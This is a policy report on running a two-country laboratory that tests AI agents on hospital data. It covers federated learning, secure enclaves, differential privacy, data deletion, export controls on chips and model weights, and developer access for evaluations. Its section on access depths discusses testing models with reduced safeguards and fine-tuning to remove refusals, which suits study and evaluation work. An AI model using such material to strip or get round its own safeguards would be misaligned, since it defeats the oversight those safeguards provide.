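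Institutions can also train a model together by exchanging updates to its weights instead of records. Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues (2021) did this with 20 institutions in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*. Their shared model predicted how much oxygen patients would need, and scored 16% better on average across the sites than models trained at a single site. But the updates can reveal training data. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed images and text from such updates in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Federated training reduces the number of copies of the records, but the model's weights can still contain data from them.

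A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while the processor uses them, so that even the operator's administrators should be unable to read them. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program is running inside. With this statement, the hospital could check that the enclave contains only the agreed test, and the developer could check that nobody can copy the model.

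In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI security institute, using a small public model and public questions in place of secret ones. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but not that it would withstand a determined attack. The following year, researchers reported an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and obtained secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. A cloud customer may accept this risk, but in a joint laboratory the host country always has physical access. The partner should therefore be able to inspect the machine room or have the most sensitive tests run on a machine in its own country.

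### A mathematical limit on what results reveal

Human checkers cannot foresee every comparison someone might make between results. Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to the results. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006).

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one patient is in only one of them. A method M for producing results has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

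P(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in S),

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. If ε is small, the results are almost equally likely with and without the patient, so they reveal little about that person.

Suppose an attacker sees the results and guesses whether the patient is in the data. Let p be the probability that the attacker guesses "in" when this is true, and q the probability of guessing "in" when it is false. The attacker's advantage is p − q, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. The definition gives two limits, one for each guess:

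p ≤ exp(ε) × q and 1 − q ≤ exp(ε) × (1 − p).

The advantage is greatest when both sides are equal in each case. Solving the two equations gives q = 1/(exp(ε) + 1) and p = exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1), and therefore

p − q ≤ (exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1).

At ε = 1 the advantage is at most 0.46. At best, an attacker could guess "in" 73% of the time when the patient is in the data and 27% of the time when the patient is not. If the laboratory gives two users results at ε = 1 each, with separately drawn noise, and they pool those results, the parameters add up to ε = 2 and the limit rises to 0.76. The laboratory therefore needs one privacy budget for the whole dataset, since a separate budget for each user would protect patients only if users never shared their results. To keep the limit for the pair at 0.46, it would have to give each user ε = 0.5.

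The loss of accuracy is greater for smaller groups. Suppose the agent made serious errors in 150 of 3,000 letters, with one letter per patient. At ε = 1, the standard method adds noise larger than 5 in only 0.7% of cases, so the published error rate would almost always be between 4.8% and 5.2%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if 12 of the patients have a rare disease and the agent made errors with three of them, the noise has a 14% chance of exceeding 2. The result for this group would be nearly useless, although these may be the patients for whom a test matters most.

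Real projects have often chosen large values of ε to preserve accuracy. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the population data that states use to draw electoral districts after the 2020 census. At that value, the formula gives a limit so close to 1 that it guarantees almost no privacy, although the noise may still block many actual attacks. Google trained its language model VaultGemma (2025) with an ε of at most 2 per sequence of text and found no detectable memorisation, but reported that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. (Both used a slightly weaker definition that allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.) A firm is unlikely to accept such a loss of performance in a product it wants to sell, so differential privacy is more practical for publishing test scores than for training the agent.

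### The hospital records from admission to deletion

For the hospital test, querying in place is the best choice. The hospital in A prepares an extract of 10,000 records without names, addresses or identity numbers, and the laboratory loads it into a secure processing environment. The agent runs there with an invented appointment calendar and invented email addresses, so it cannot contact a real patient. Clinicians from A review the letters. The firm's engineers see the scores and descriptions of typical errors, but they use invented records to develop and repair the agent.

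The model inside the agent could undermine this arrangement if the developer in C keeps it on its own servers, because every request from the agent would send part of a patient's record to C. That would be a transfer to a third country, even if the engineers from B never saw a record. The laboratory would need either a copy of the model on its own machines or a separate legal way to send the data to C, with a promise from the developer not to keep the requests or train on them. If it can get neither, it should use only invented records.

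Deleting the original extract at the end of the project is not enough, because the test will have left patient details elsewhere. The European Health Data Space rules require deletion from the secure processing environment within six months after a permit expires, and a contract can set an earlier date.

| Item | Can it contain patient data? | What to do at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 records | Yes | Delete them, including backups |
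| Draft letters, logs and the agent's memory | Yes | Delete them after a clinician has written up the errors without personal details |
| Requests stored by the developer in C | Yes, if the model ran there | Obtain written confirmation of deletion |
| Weights trained on the records | Possibly | Delete this version and return to the original weights |
| Published scores | Not if the checks worked | Keep them |
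| The rules for selecting the records | No | Keep them, so that the hospital can rebuild the extract |

Weights are the hardest item if the firm has already put the retrained model into its product. Researchers have developed ways to make a model "unlearn" specific data, but nobody can yet reliably prove that the data's influence is gone, so the firm would have to train the model again from the original weights without the records. By then it may have sold the agent to several hospitals and might prefer to pay a fine. The laboratory therefore has to decide before training starts whether a model may leave, and it should refuse by default.

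Quick deletion also has a disadvantage for patients. If the agent harms someone a year later, investigators may no longer have the logs they need to check whether the test had already shown the fault. Keeping all the logs at the laboratory for years would create a new target for thieves. The hospital has to keep the original records anyway, so it would be better for the hospital to hold a sealed copy of the logs for a fixed period, if national law allows it. The laboratory could keep the exact version of the agent and the rules for selecting the records, so that investigators could repeat the test.

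## Export controls inside a shared laboratory

The hospital test could need an export licence even if every patient record and machine stays in country A. Export controls are laws that require government permission before someone supplies certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country or to particular people. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether a supplier needs a licence usually depends on whether the item is on a control list, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

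An agent that writes discharge letters is unlikely to be on any export control list. The laboratory's chips may well be on one, and so may some of the technical knowledge from a security test. The developer's government may also have restricted the model inside the agent, as the US did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Exports that cross no border

A deemed export is the disclosure of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. Examples from SEMI (2026), the semiconductor industry's trade association, include emails, demonstrations, training sessions, access to a computer, and tours on which visitors can inspect equipment. For this rule, US law defines a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It treats the disclosure as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or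 permanent resident. If the laboratory were in the US and showed controlled source code to the engineer from D, it would legally have exported the code to D.

Using a machine is usually not enough to cause a deemed export. An engineer who gives the agent a record and reads the resulting letter learns what the product does but not how to build it, and learns even less about the chip it runs on. An administrator who can open source code or design files could learn how to build it. The laboratory can therefore avoid many deemed exports by giving visitors ordinary user accounts.

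A re-export happens when an item moves from one foreign country to another and the law of its country of origin still applies. The US claims this authority over its own products and over many foreign products made with US technology, including most advanced AI chips. A laboratory in A would make a deemed re-export if it showed controlled US technology to the engineer from D. US law also covers transfers within a foreign country, such as when a server changes owner.

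Technical assistance means help such as repairs, training or advice. A specialist in country A who fixes a program in country B by phone may need a licence if the program is for a weapons project, even though no product was sent. Emailing model weights to B is a simpler case because a file crosses a border, so it matters only whether the law controls those weights.

Remote access is harder to classify. A user in country B can run a program on a chip in country A, and only the instructions and answers cross the border. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on dual-use items, used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. Lawyers widely cited this advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).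 BIS made a large exception to it in November 2026.

### Why confidential testing can lose the research exclusions

Most export-control systems do not cover information that is already public, such as a journal article or a program on an open website. US regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons.

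A confidential test for a company doesn't fit this definition, because a laboratory that lets the hospital firm forbid publication has accepted a commercial restriction. But a sponsor may check a draft for patentable inventions or its own secrets if this delays publication only temporarily. The published part of the test would therefore probably stay within the exclusion if the contract let the firm delay publication briefly and remove its secrets, but not suppress its score. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled source code that the firm brings to the laboratory stays controlled even if the laboratory publishes its findings.

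The EU and the UK have a narrower exclusion for "basic scientific research", which is work mainly meant to discover fundamental principles and not directed at a specific practical aim. Testing whether an AI agent writes safe discharge letters has a practical aim, so a laboratory in France could not rely on this exclusion even if it published everything. It would have to rely on the exclusion for public information, which applies only once the results are public.

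Information that loses an exclusion needs a licence only if it is controlled, and most results of a hospital test would not be. The exclusions matter more for a laboratory that tests cyber security or military systems.

### US rules on chips and remote computing

The BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers now need a US licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to about 45 countries. The rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the unauthorised passing on of goods. Suppliers don't need a licence for these five countries if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the US and the supplier reports the shipments every month.

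These conditions would affect Malaysia's planned government cloud. If a Malaysian agency received the chips itself, its supplier would need a licence, but an American cloud company could receive the same chips without one. The exemption therefore favours the operators that the Malaysian government would find hardest to control.

A second set of US controls applies worldwide to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips even to these companies' foreign subsidiaries.

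The November rule extends this to rented computing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for these companies. BIS calculates a chip's performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres that pool their machines count as one, so splitting work between buildings does not avoid the limit.

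The operator of a laboratory also has duties, even if it imported nothing itself. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can need a licence once the operator starts selling their capacity to a restricted company. Suppliers must also get information on who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the operator refuses or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A chip supplier will therefore probably require a joint laboratory to show how it checks its users, even if the founding agreement does not mention this.

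Data centres that already serve these companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, but it would not exempt AI testing.

BIS's legal power to do all of this is doubtful. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court might eventually strike down part of the rule, but a small laboratory should still follow it, because a chip supplier is unlikely to risk a penalty to help the laboratory test whether the rule is valid.

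### US rules on model weights

As of December 2026, the US has no general licence requirement specifically for model weights. It briefly had one on paper under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 close partners, and it created a control category for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) gives the threshold for that category as 10²⁶ computing operations during training. BIS did not think any model met the criteria at the time.

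Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the earlier one, including its category for weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the replacement as more targeted because it focuses on particular destinations and customers instead of licensing chips everywhere.

The US government can restrict a particular model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* quotes the letter, which expressly covered deemed exports and deemed re-exports, so it applied to a foreign engineer in California as well as to a customer in Berlin. Anthropic said it could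 not separate foreign users from others at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that access began to return on 1 July. A later National Law Review article, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, reported that only approved US institutions could use Mythos. Both accounts can be correct, because a developer does not have to offer a model to everyone once a licence requirement ends.

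Lutnick's letter was unusual because it treated access to a model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this new, along with the claim that the regulations cover the model itself and not only its weights or code. The underlying difficulty, as Reddie (2026) describes it in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that the weights stay in the US while people all over the world use the model's capabilities. The government withdrew the order within weeks, so no court has decided whether the letter's reading of the regulations is correct.

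A future licence system for weights could also face a challenge under the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any such system include protections for speech. A joint laboratory can sensibly assume that weights are mostly free of US licence requirements today, but that a single letter from the US government could immediately impose one on a particular model.

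### European, Japanese and South Korean rules

These countries coordinate many of their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states maintain common lists of sensitive items. Each country writes its own law, and the differences affect who may see what inside a shared laboratory.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods, as well as software and technology sent electronically or made available to people outside the EU. Giving someone in Manila access to a file on a server in Paris can therefore be an export. The EU has a general authorisation for exporting most listed items to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the UK and the US. A laboratory run with Canada could usually rely on this authorisation, but one run with the Philippines or India would need another licence for the same items.

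British law also concentrates on transfers out of the country, and it has its own general licences. Japan and South Korea, like the US, control some disclosures within their borders. Japan's rules depend mainly on the recipient's residence, but since May 2022 they have also covered residents under strong foreign influence, such as those who work for a foreign company or get a large share of their income from a foreign government. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act covers transfers of strategic technology from Koreans to foreigners, including transfers within the country. A separate Korean law protects "national core technology", such as some semiconductor know-how.

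For the engineer from D, who works for a firm from B, these rules lead to different results:

| Where the laboratory is | Does showing controlled technology to the engineer count as an export? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes, to D, unless the engineer is also a US permanent resident |
| EU | Generally not while the engineer is in the EU; help for a weapons project can still need a licence |
| United Kingdom | Generally not while the engineer is in the UK, except in cases such as a known link to weapons of mass destruction |
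| Japan | Yes if the engineer is a non-resident, and probably also after becoming a resident, because a foreign firm is the employer |
| South Korea | Yes if a Korean person or company discloses strategic technology |

US law can apply even when the laboratory is in another country. If the technology came from the US, an operator in Paris may have to comply with both the EU's rules and the US rules on deemed re-exports. None of the four non-US systems appears to have a general licence requirement for the weights of ordinary AI models. Those systems could still control a model made for a listed purpose, or one that a user intends for a weapons programme.

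### The San Francisco Declaration

The US signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. All of them take part in Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI. A US official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign too, according to A News.

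The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mostly defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories agree that protecting both is a shared task and promise to set up working groups. Five proposed groups would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security of AI.

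The declaration does not grant licences or remove any existing duty to get one. Its passage on enforcement refers to the signatories' "respective policies", which suggests that each country keeps its own rules. The clearest evidence is that Singapore signed on the same day that BIS announced the new licence requirement for advanced chips going there. The UAE also signed, and suppliers still need licences to send most advanced chips there.

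The declaration could matter later if, for example, its group on safe harbours proposes easier terms for approved facilities. A joint laboratory would be a natural candidate. But until governments change their regulations, a laboratory run by two signatories has the same licence duties as before. The text does not name China, though Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that many people see it as an attempt to build a bloc without China. That could make a joint laboratory with a non-signatory politically harder, even if the law permits it.

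### Five hard cases in the hospital laboratory

The engineer from D will often need no export licence, because operating the agent on invented records reveals no controlled technology and the agent's own source code is probably not on a control list. That changes if the engineer joins a security test that uses controlled software, or if the model is under an order like the one to Anthropic. Under that order, typing a single question could have been an illegal export. The operator should therefore check each person's nationality against the particular items they will see, instead of deciding once whether they may enter the building.

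Suppose next that the firm's staff stay in B and use A's chips over a network. The November rule does not require a licence for this use if no owner comes from a restricted country. But a fund in E indirectly controls the firm, and if E were China, the firm's computing would count towards the US limit. The test needs eight chips, which equal 128,000 units (750 chips equal about 12 million), or roughly 1% of the limit. One ordinary test would therefore leave the laboratory far below the limit, though it would need to add up the use by all such customers.

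An older control could also affect a small laboratory. BIS now interprets it as covering chips exported for a restricted company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing. According to Holland & Knight, this test has no minimum size. If the laboratory bought 14 chips and planned to give eight of them to such a company, the company's share would be 57%. The machine could then need a licence even though the laboratory is nowhere near the 12 million limit. The simplest protection is a rule that no single company may use more than, say, a quarter of the machine over a year.

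The third case is a model that the firm has fine-tuned, meaning trained further, and wants to take home. Privacy law may already prevent this. For export control, the starting model matters much more than the extra training. Suppose the firm trains a model with 7 billion weights, making three passes over 10,000 records of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, using the usual estimate of six per weight and token. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted up to 10²⁵ operations of extra training on a model with published weights, over a million times as many.

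The result would be different if the developer in C had supplied secret weights under a licence. The fine-tuned copy would still contain almost everything in the original, so the laboratory should assume the original restrictions still apply. Published weights are much less of a problem, since anyone in B could already have downloaded them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at other points.

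A test report can itself contain controlled knowledge. If the testers successfully attack the hospital's booking system through the agent, they can report that the attack worked without raising an export problem. But an appendix with the attack program and instructions for adapting it to other hospitals might fall under the controls on intrusion software, which is software that evades a computer's defences. These controls have exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities to those who can fix them, but the exceptions might not cover every reader of the report. The laboratory should write one document with the score and a general description for all users, and another with the technical details for people it has checked. It should decide this before the engineers share drafts by email.

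If the laboratory promises to publish all its results, export law will generally stop restricting them once they are public. Under the US exclusion, even unpublished drafts may be exempt if the work counts as fundamental research. But full publication could also mean publishing the attack program, so a government might ask for a right to block publication on security grounds. Accepting such a veto would probably take the affected work outside the US exclusion, because the researchers would no longer be free to publish. The founders should limit any veto to a separate security programme, so that it doesn't bring hospital tests under export controls as well.

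### Ways to comply

The operator could hold one licence for the whole laboratory, listing the controlled items, the permitted countries and the security conditions, and users would sign up to its terms. This suits a small firm, which would not have to hire export lawyers in two countries. However, the operator would often need separate licences from A, B and the US, because no government can give another's permission. The operator would also be responsible for mistakes by people it does not employ, and everyone could lose the licence if one user seriously breached it.

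Separate licences for each project are more precise, because an official can judge one product, one team and one purpose, and can refuse a risky project without affecting the others. However, they require many applications. Suppose 10% of engineers come from countries that trigger a licence requirement and each project has a team of five. If nationalities are spread at random, the chance that a team includes at least one such engineer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In a laboratory with 20 projects, about eight would need a licence. The US government's official time limit for most decisions is 90 days, as long as the longest of EuroHPC's small allocations.

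The laboratory could keep controlled source code, secret weights and attack programs in a locked room with its own network and do everything else in an open area, so that only people who work in the locked room would need clearance for those items. Universities use similar arrangements for sensitive research. This arrangement costs more, and staff would have to classify files correctly at the start, since a controlled file in the open area is available to everyone there. They would also need to notice when an ordinary project produces something sensitive, such as an attack on a booking system.

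The most ambitious option is an area in which approved people from allied countries need no licences. The best precedent is AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. Since September 2024, a US exemption has let approved users in the three countries exchange most military items and know-how without individual licences, though a list of excluded technologies still requires them. In April 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also removed most licence requirements for dual-use exports to Australia and the UK, which would help a civilian laboratory more than the military exemption.

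Australia, the UK and the US were already among the world's closest allies, yet they took three years from announcing their partnership to get the licence exemption working. The US Congress required the other two to have export controls comparable to its own. Australia responded by making it an offence to disclose certain controlled technology to many foreign citizens inside Australia without a permit, though it exempted citizens of the UK, the US and a list of other countries. A licence-free area can therefore make work easier for staff from the two host countries and harder for staff from countries that are not exempt. The founders of a joint laboratory should count how many such staff they expect before they copy this model.

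The US arrangement with the UAE relies on approved organisations instead. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries otherwise mostly reserved for close allies, but kept a licence requirement for advanced chips. Government agencies in the UAE and organisations on an approved list are exempt. The list includes eight American technology companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 got approval for 270 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

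A joint laboratory could ask for the same kind of approval, but its legal form might make approval harder to get. The UAE's exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or agencies' contractors and grantees. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi set up as a company owned by two governments would therefore need its own place on the list. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the application process for private companies as undefined. The exemption also requires every end user to be on the list, and it is unclear whether a firm that rents a few hours on the machine would count as an end user. If it did, admitting one small, unlisted company could end the exemption for that machine.

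Most two-country laboratories seem best served by separate zones, with the operator holding a licence for the controlled zone. The hospital firm would normally work in the open zone and need no licence, while the operator would handle the few items that might require one. A licence-free area is worth seeking only if the laboratory's main work involves controlled technology, as it might at a defence laboratory.

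### Whether strict controls defeat the purpose

Critics of strict controls argue that they undermine the purpose of a joint laboratory, which is to let people from two countries test the same system and trust the result. If country A's staff can inspect the code and logs but country B's can see only a score, B has to trust A, and an ordinary contract for testing services would have given B as much. Controls can also make the laboratory unreliable. If it had been testing Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, it would have lost access to the model mid-test and could not have foreseen this from any published rule.

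President Macron made a similar point at the G7 summit that month, telling Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that a US power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as their foreign customers. Partners can respond by choosing Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Those models also carry legal risks, but nobody can switch off a copy already on the laboratory's machine. Strict controls could therefore leave the US with less influence over which models its partners test and buy.

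Those who worry about diversion answer that friendly countries have already served as a way around the rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the US restricted chip exports to China. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared to be able to rent time on them in those countries. A joint laboratory might offer them another route, with cheap computing, users from several countries and an official reputation that discourages questions. In the critics' view, the partner's good intentions are not enough, because the risk comes from its customers and their owners.

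The reply is strong for large data centres but weaker for computing time in a testing laboratory. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the laboratory with 1,000,000 GPU-hours a year can provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that year. This is 1.4% of the 10²⁶ operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models, so a company that secretly used every hour could not train such a model. It could still fine-tune an existing model for a harmful purpose, so the laboratory needs to check what users run. The operator can end the unauthorised use by closing the account.

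Copies are more dangerous than access on site, because nobody can recall secret weights or an attack program once they have left the building. We think the laboratory should therefore be strict about anything a user could carry away and use elsewhere, and fairly generous about letting people from both countries run tests and examine results on its machines. A critic of the controls could accept that if country B's staff can see enough to check country A's work. Someone worried about diversion could accept it if the operator knows who owns the organisations using the laboratory and keeps the controlled zone small enough to watch. They would still disagree about models so capable that a few questions could reveal something dangerous. For those models, even access may need a licence, but the government should publish the conditions before a laboratory builds a test around them.

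## Access to the AI models under test, and recognition of the results

An export licence removes a government's objection to a test, but whoever holds the model still has to agree to the test. In the hospital case, that is the developer in country C, which has signed nothing with A or B. The laboratory has to ask more of the developer if its testers want to see further into the model.

### Five depths of access

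The most limited form of access is ordinary use, in which testers send requests through the same interface as customers and read the replies. This shows how the product behaves in normal work, which is most of what a hospital wants to know, but it is a poor way to rule out rare faults. If the testers see no dangerous letter in 3,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer only has to accept the laboratory as a customer, but its terms of use will probably forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. The firm from B cannot waive those terms for the developer's model, even if it permits attacks on its own agent, which runs on that model.

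A developer can also supply the model with reduced safeguards, for example without the filters or without the training that makes it refuse. Testers can then tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or merely refuses, which matters because a criminal may find a way past the refusal. This version is also more dangerous, and a test using it can cause harm outside the laboratory. An ordinary account doesn't include it, so the developer has to agree separately to provide it, and the developer's government may want to be involved in that decision.

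Fine-tuning the model on the testers' own examples can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and it shows how easily a customer could remove the safeguards. It also creates a new, possibly harmful version of the model and a set of examples that would help anyone repeat the process. Both the developer and whoever supplied the examples have to consent.

Testers who can see the model's internal workings don't have to infer everything from its replies. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. Suppose that for a certain record the agent gives a tenfold overdose in one letter out of 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 letters for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the dose is a single token, testers who can see the probabilities can read off the risk at that point in the letter from one request. With full access, they can also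 follow and alter the calculations that lead to the probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this can uncover behaviour that no question had revealed. Such access puts the developer's trade secrets at risk, since even the probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. The developer can reduce this risk with a special interface that keeps the weights on its own servers.

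A laboratory that holds the weights can do all of this at any time, and can repeat a test years later. But nobody can recall a stolen copy. The developer must consent to the transfer, and so must any government whose licence it needs. If the developer has published the weights, the public licence already gives the developer's consent, within its terms.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that is. Charnock and colleagues suggest simple queries when an update is minor, fine-tuning and some internal information when a model is much more capable than before, and full internal access when the decision to release a model depends on the test. For most evaluations, the appropriate time under the code is at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet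 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to use existing tools to find obvious faults, but hardly enough to design a new test or repeat one that failed.

Testing a model on the developer's servers gives the developer every secret test question, while testing it on the laboratory's machines puts the developer's weights at risk. The secure enclaves that OpenMined tried out with Anthropic could eventually protect both. Until they are more reliable, the laboratory could run published sample tasks on the developer's servers and keep its most valuable secret tasks for models it can run itself.

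### The developer's veto

Two governments can write a joint laboratory's rules, but they usually cannot make a company in C give the laboratory access to its model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that even the UK AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced evaluators, has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill.

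In September 2026 that goodwill seemed to be running out. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to give it access for the second time in a month. Other reports claimed that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

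If the reports about the White House are right, a developer's government can block a test with a request rather than a formal order like the one Anthropic received in June. A laboratory in A would then need the goodwill of a company and a government that have no part in the laboratory.

The EU is in a stronger position because its AI Act lets the European Commission, in some circumstances, require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and these might include staff of a laboratory backed by the EU. But the power to require access belongs to the Commission, so a partner such as the Philippines would gain nothing from it directly.

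Developers have good reason to be careful, because evaluators who work for several companies can carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, and a joint laboratory also admits firms that may compete with the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend protections that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire, access only to what each person needs, and a log of every action. The laboratory should put these in a contract with the developer before the test starts. The contract should also name the exact version of the model and require the developer to keep it available until the test is over and give notice before withdrawing it. The developer could check the report for trade secrets under the same publication rules as any user.

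### What national institutes have obtained

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most extensive publicly documented access to AI models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other parts of the US government can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's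 *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

Microsoft also made an agreement with the UK institute that covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations. Microsoft plans to share testing methods with institutes elsewhere, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

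South Korea's June 2026 agreement with OpenAI is more modest, a memorandum of understanding between the company and the country's AI safety institute. The two will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information for an assessment that reflects Korean language and society, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the US, the UK and Japan. The Korean science ministry announced no access to unreleased models, and the two sides still had to settle the details.

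Access is hardest to get for cyber security testing. OpenAI and Anthropic limit the cyber functions of their strongest models, so a laboratory with an ordinary account would mostly measure refusals. An institute can also lose access between one model and the next. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, which made other countries eager to learn from the institute. By September, Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

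### Whether a joint laboratory could get the same terms

A joint laboratory could probably get ordinary access to models on the same terms as a national institute, and might get a version with reduced safeguards for a small team with security clearance. It is unlikely to receive the secret weights of a leading model. CAISI acts for one government, deals with mostly American companies and does not admit commercial users, whereas a joint laboratory answers to two governments and rents its machines to firms. A developer that shares a dangerous version with a joint laboratory has to trust both countries' vetting, and may need an export licence for staff from either country.

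The laboratory can offer developers local knowledge in return for access to their models. OpenAI's agreement with South Korea shows that a developer can be interested in knowledge of the local language and society, and a laboratory with patient records and clinicians has even more to offer. A developer that wants to sell to hospitals in A has a commercial reason to let the laboratory test its model there, but much less reason to let it test how well the model attacks computer networks.

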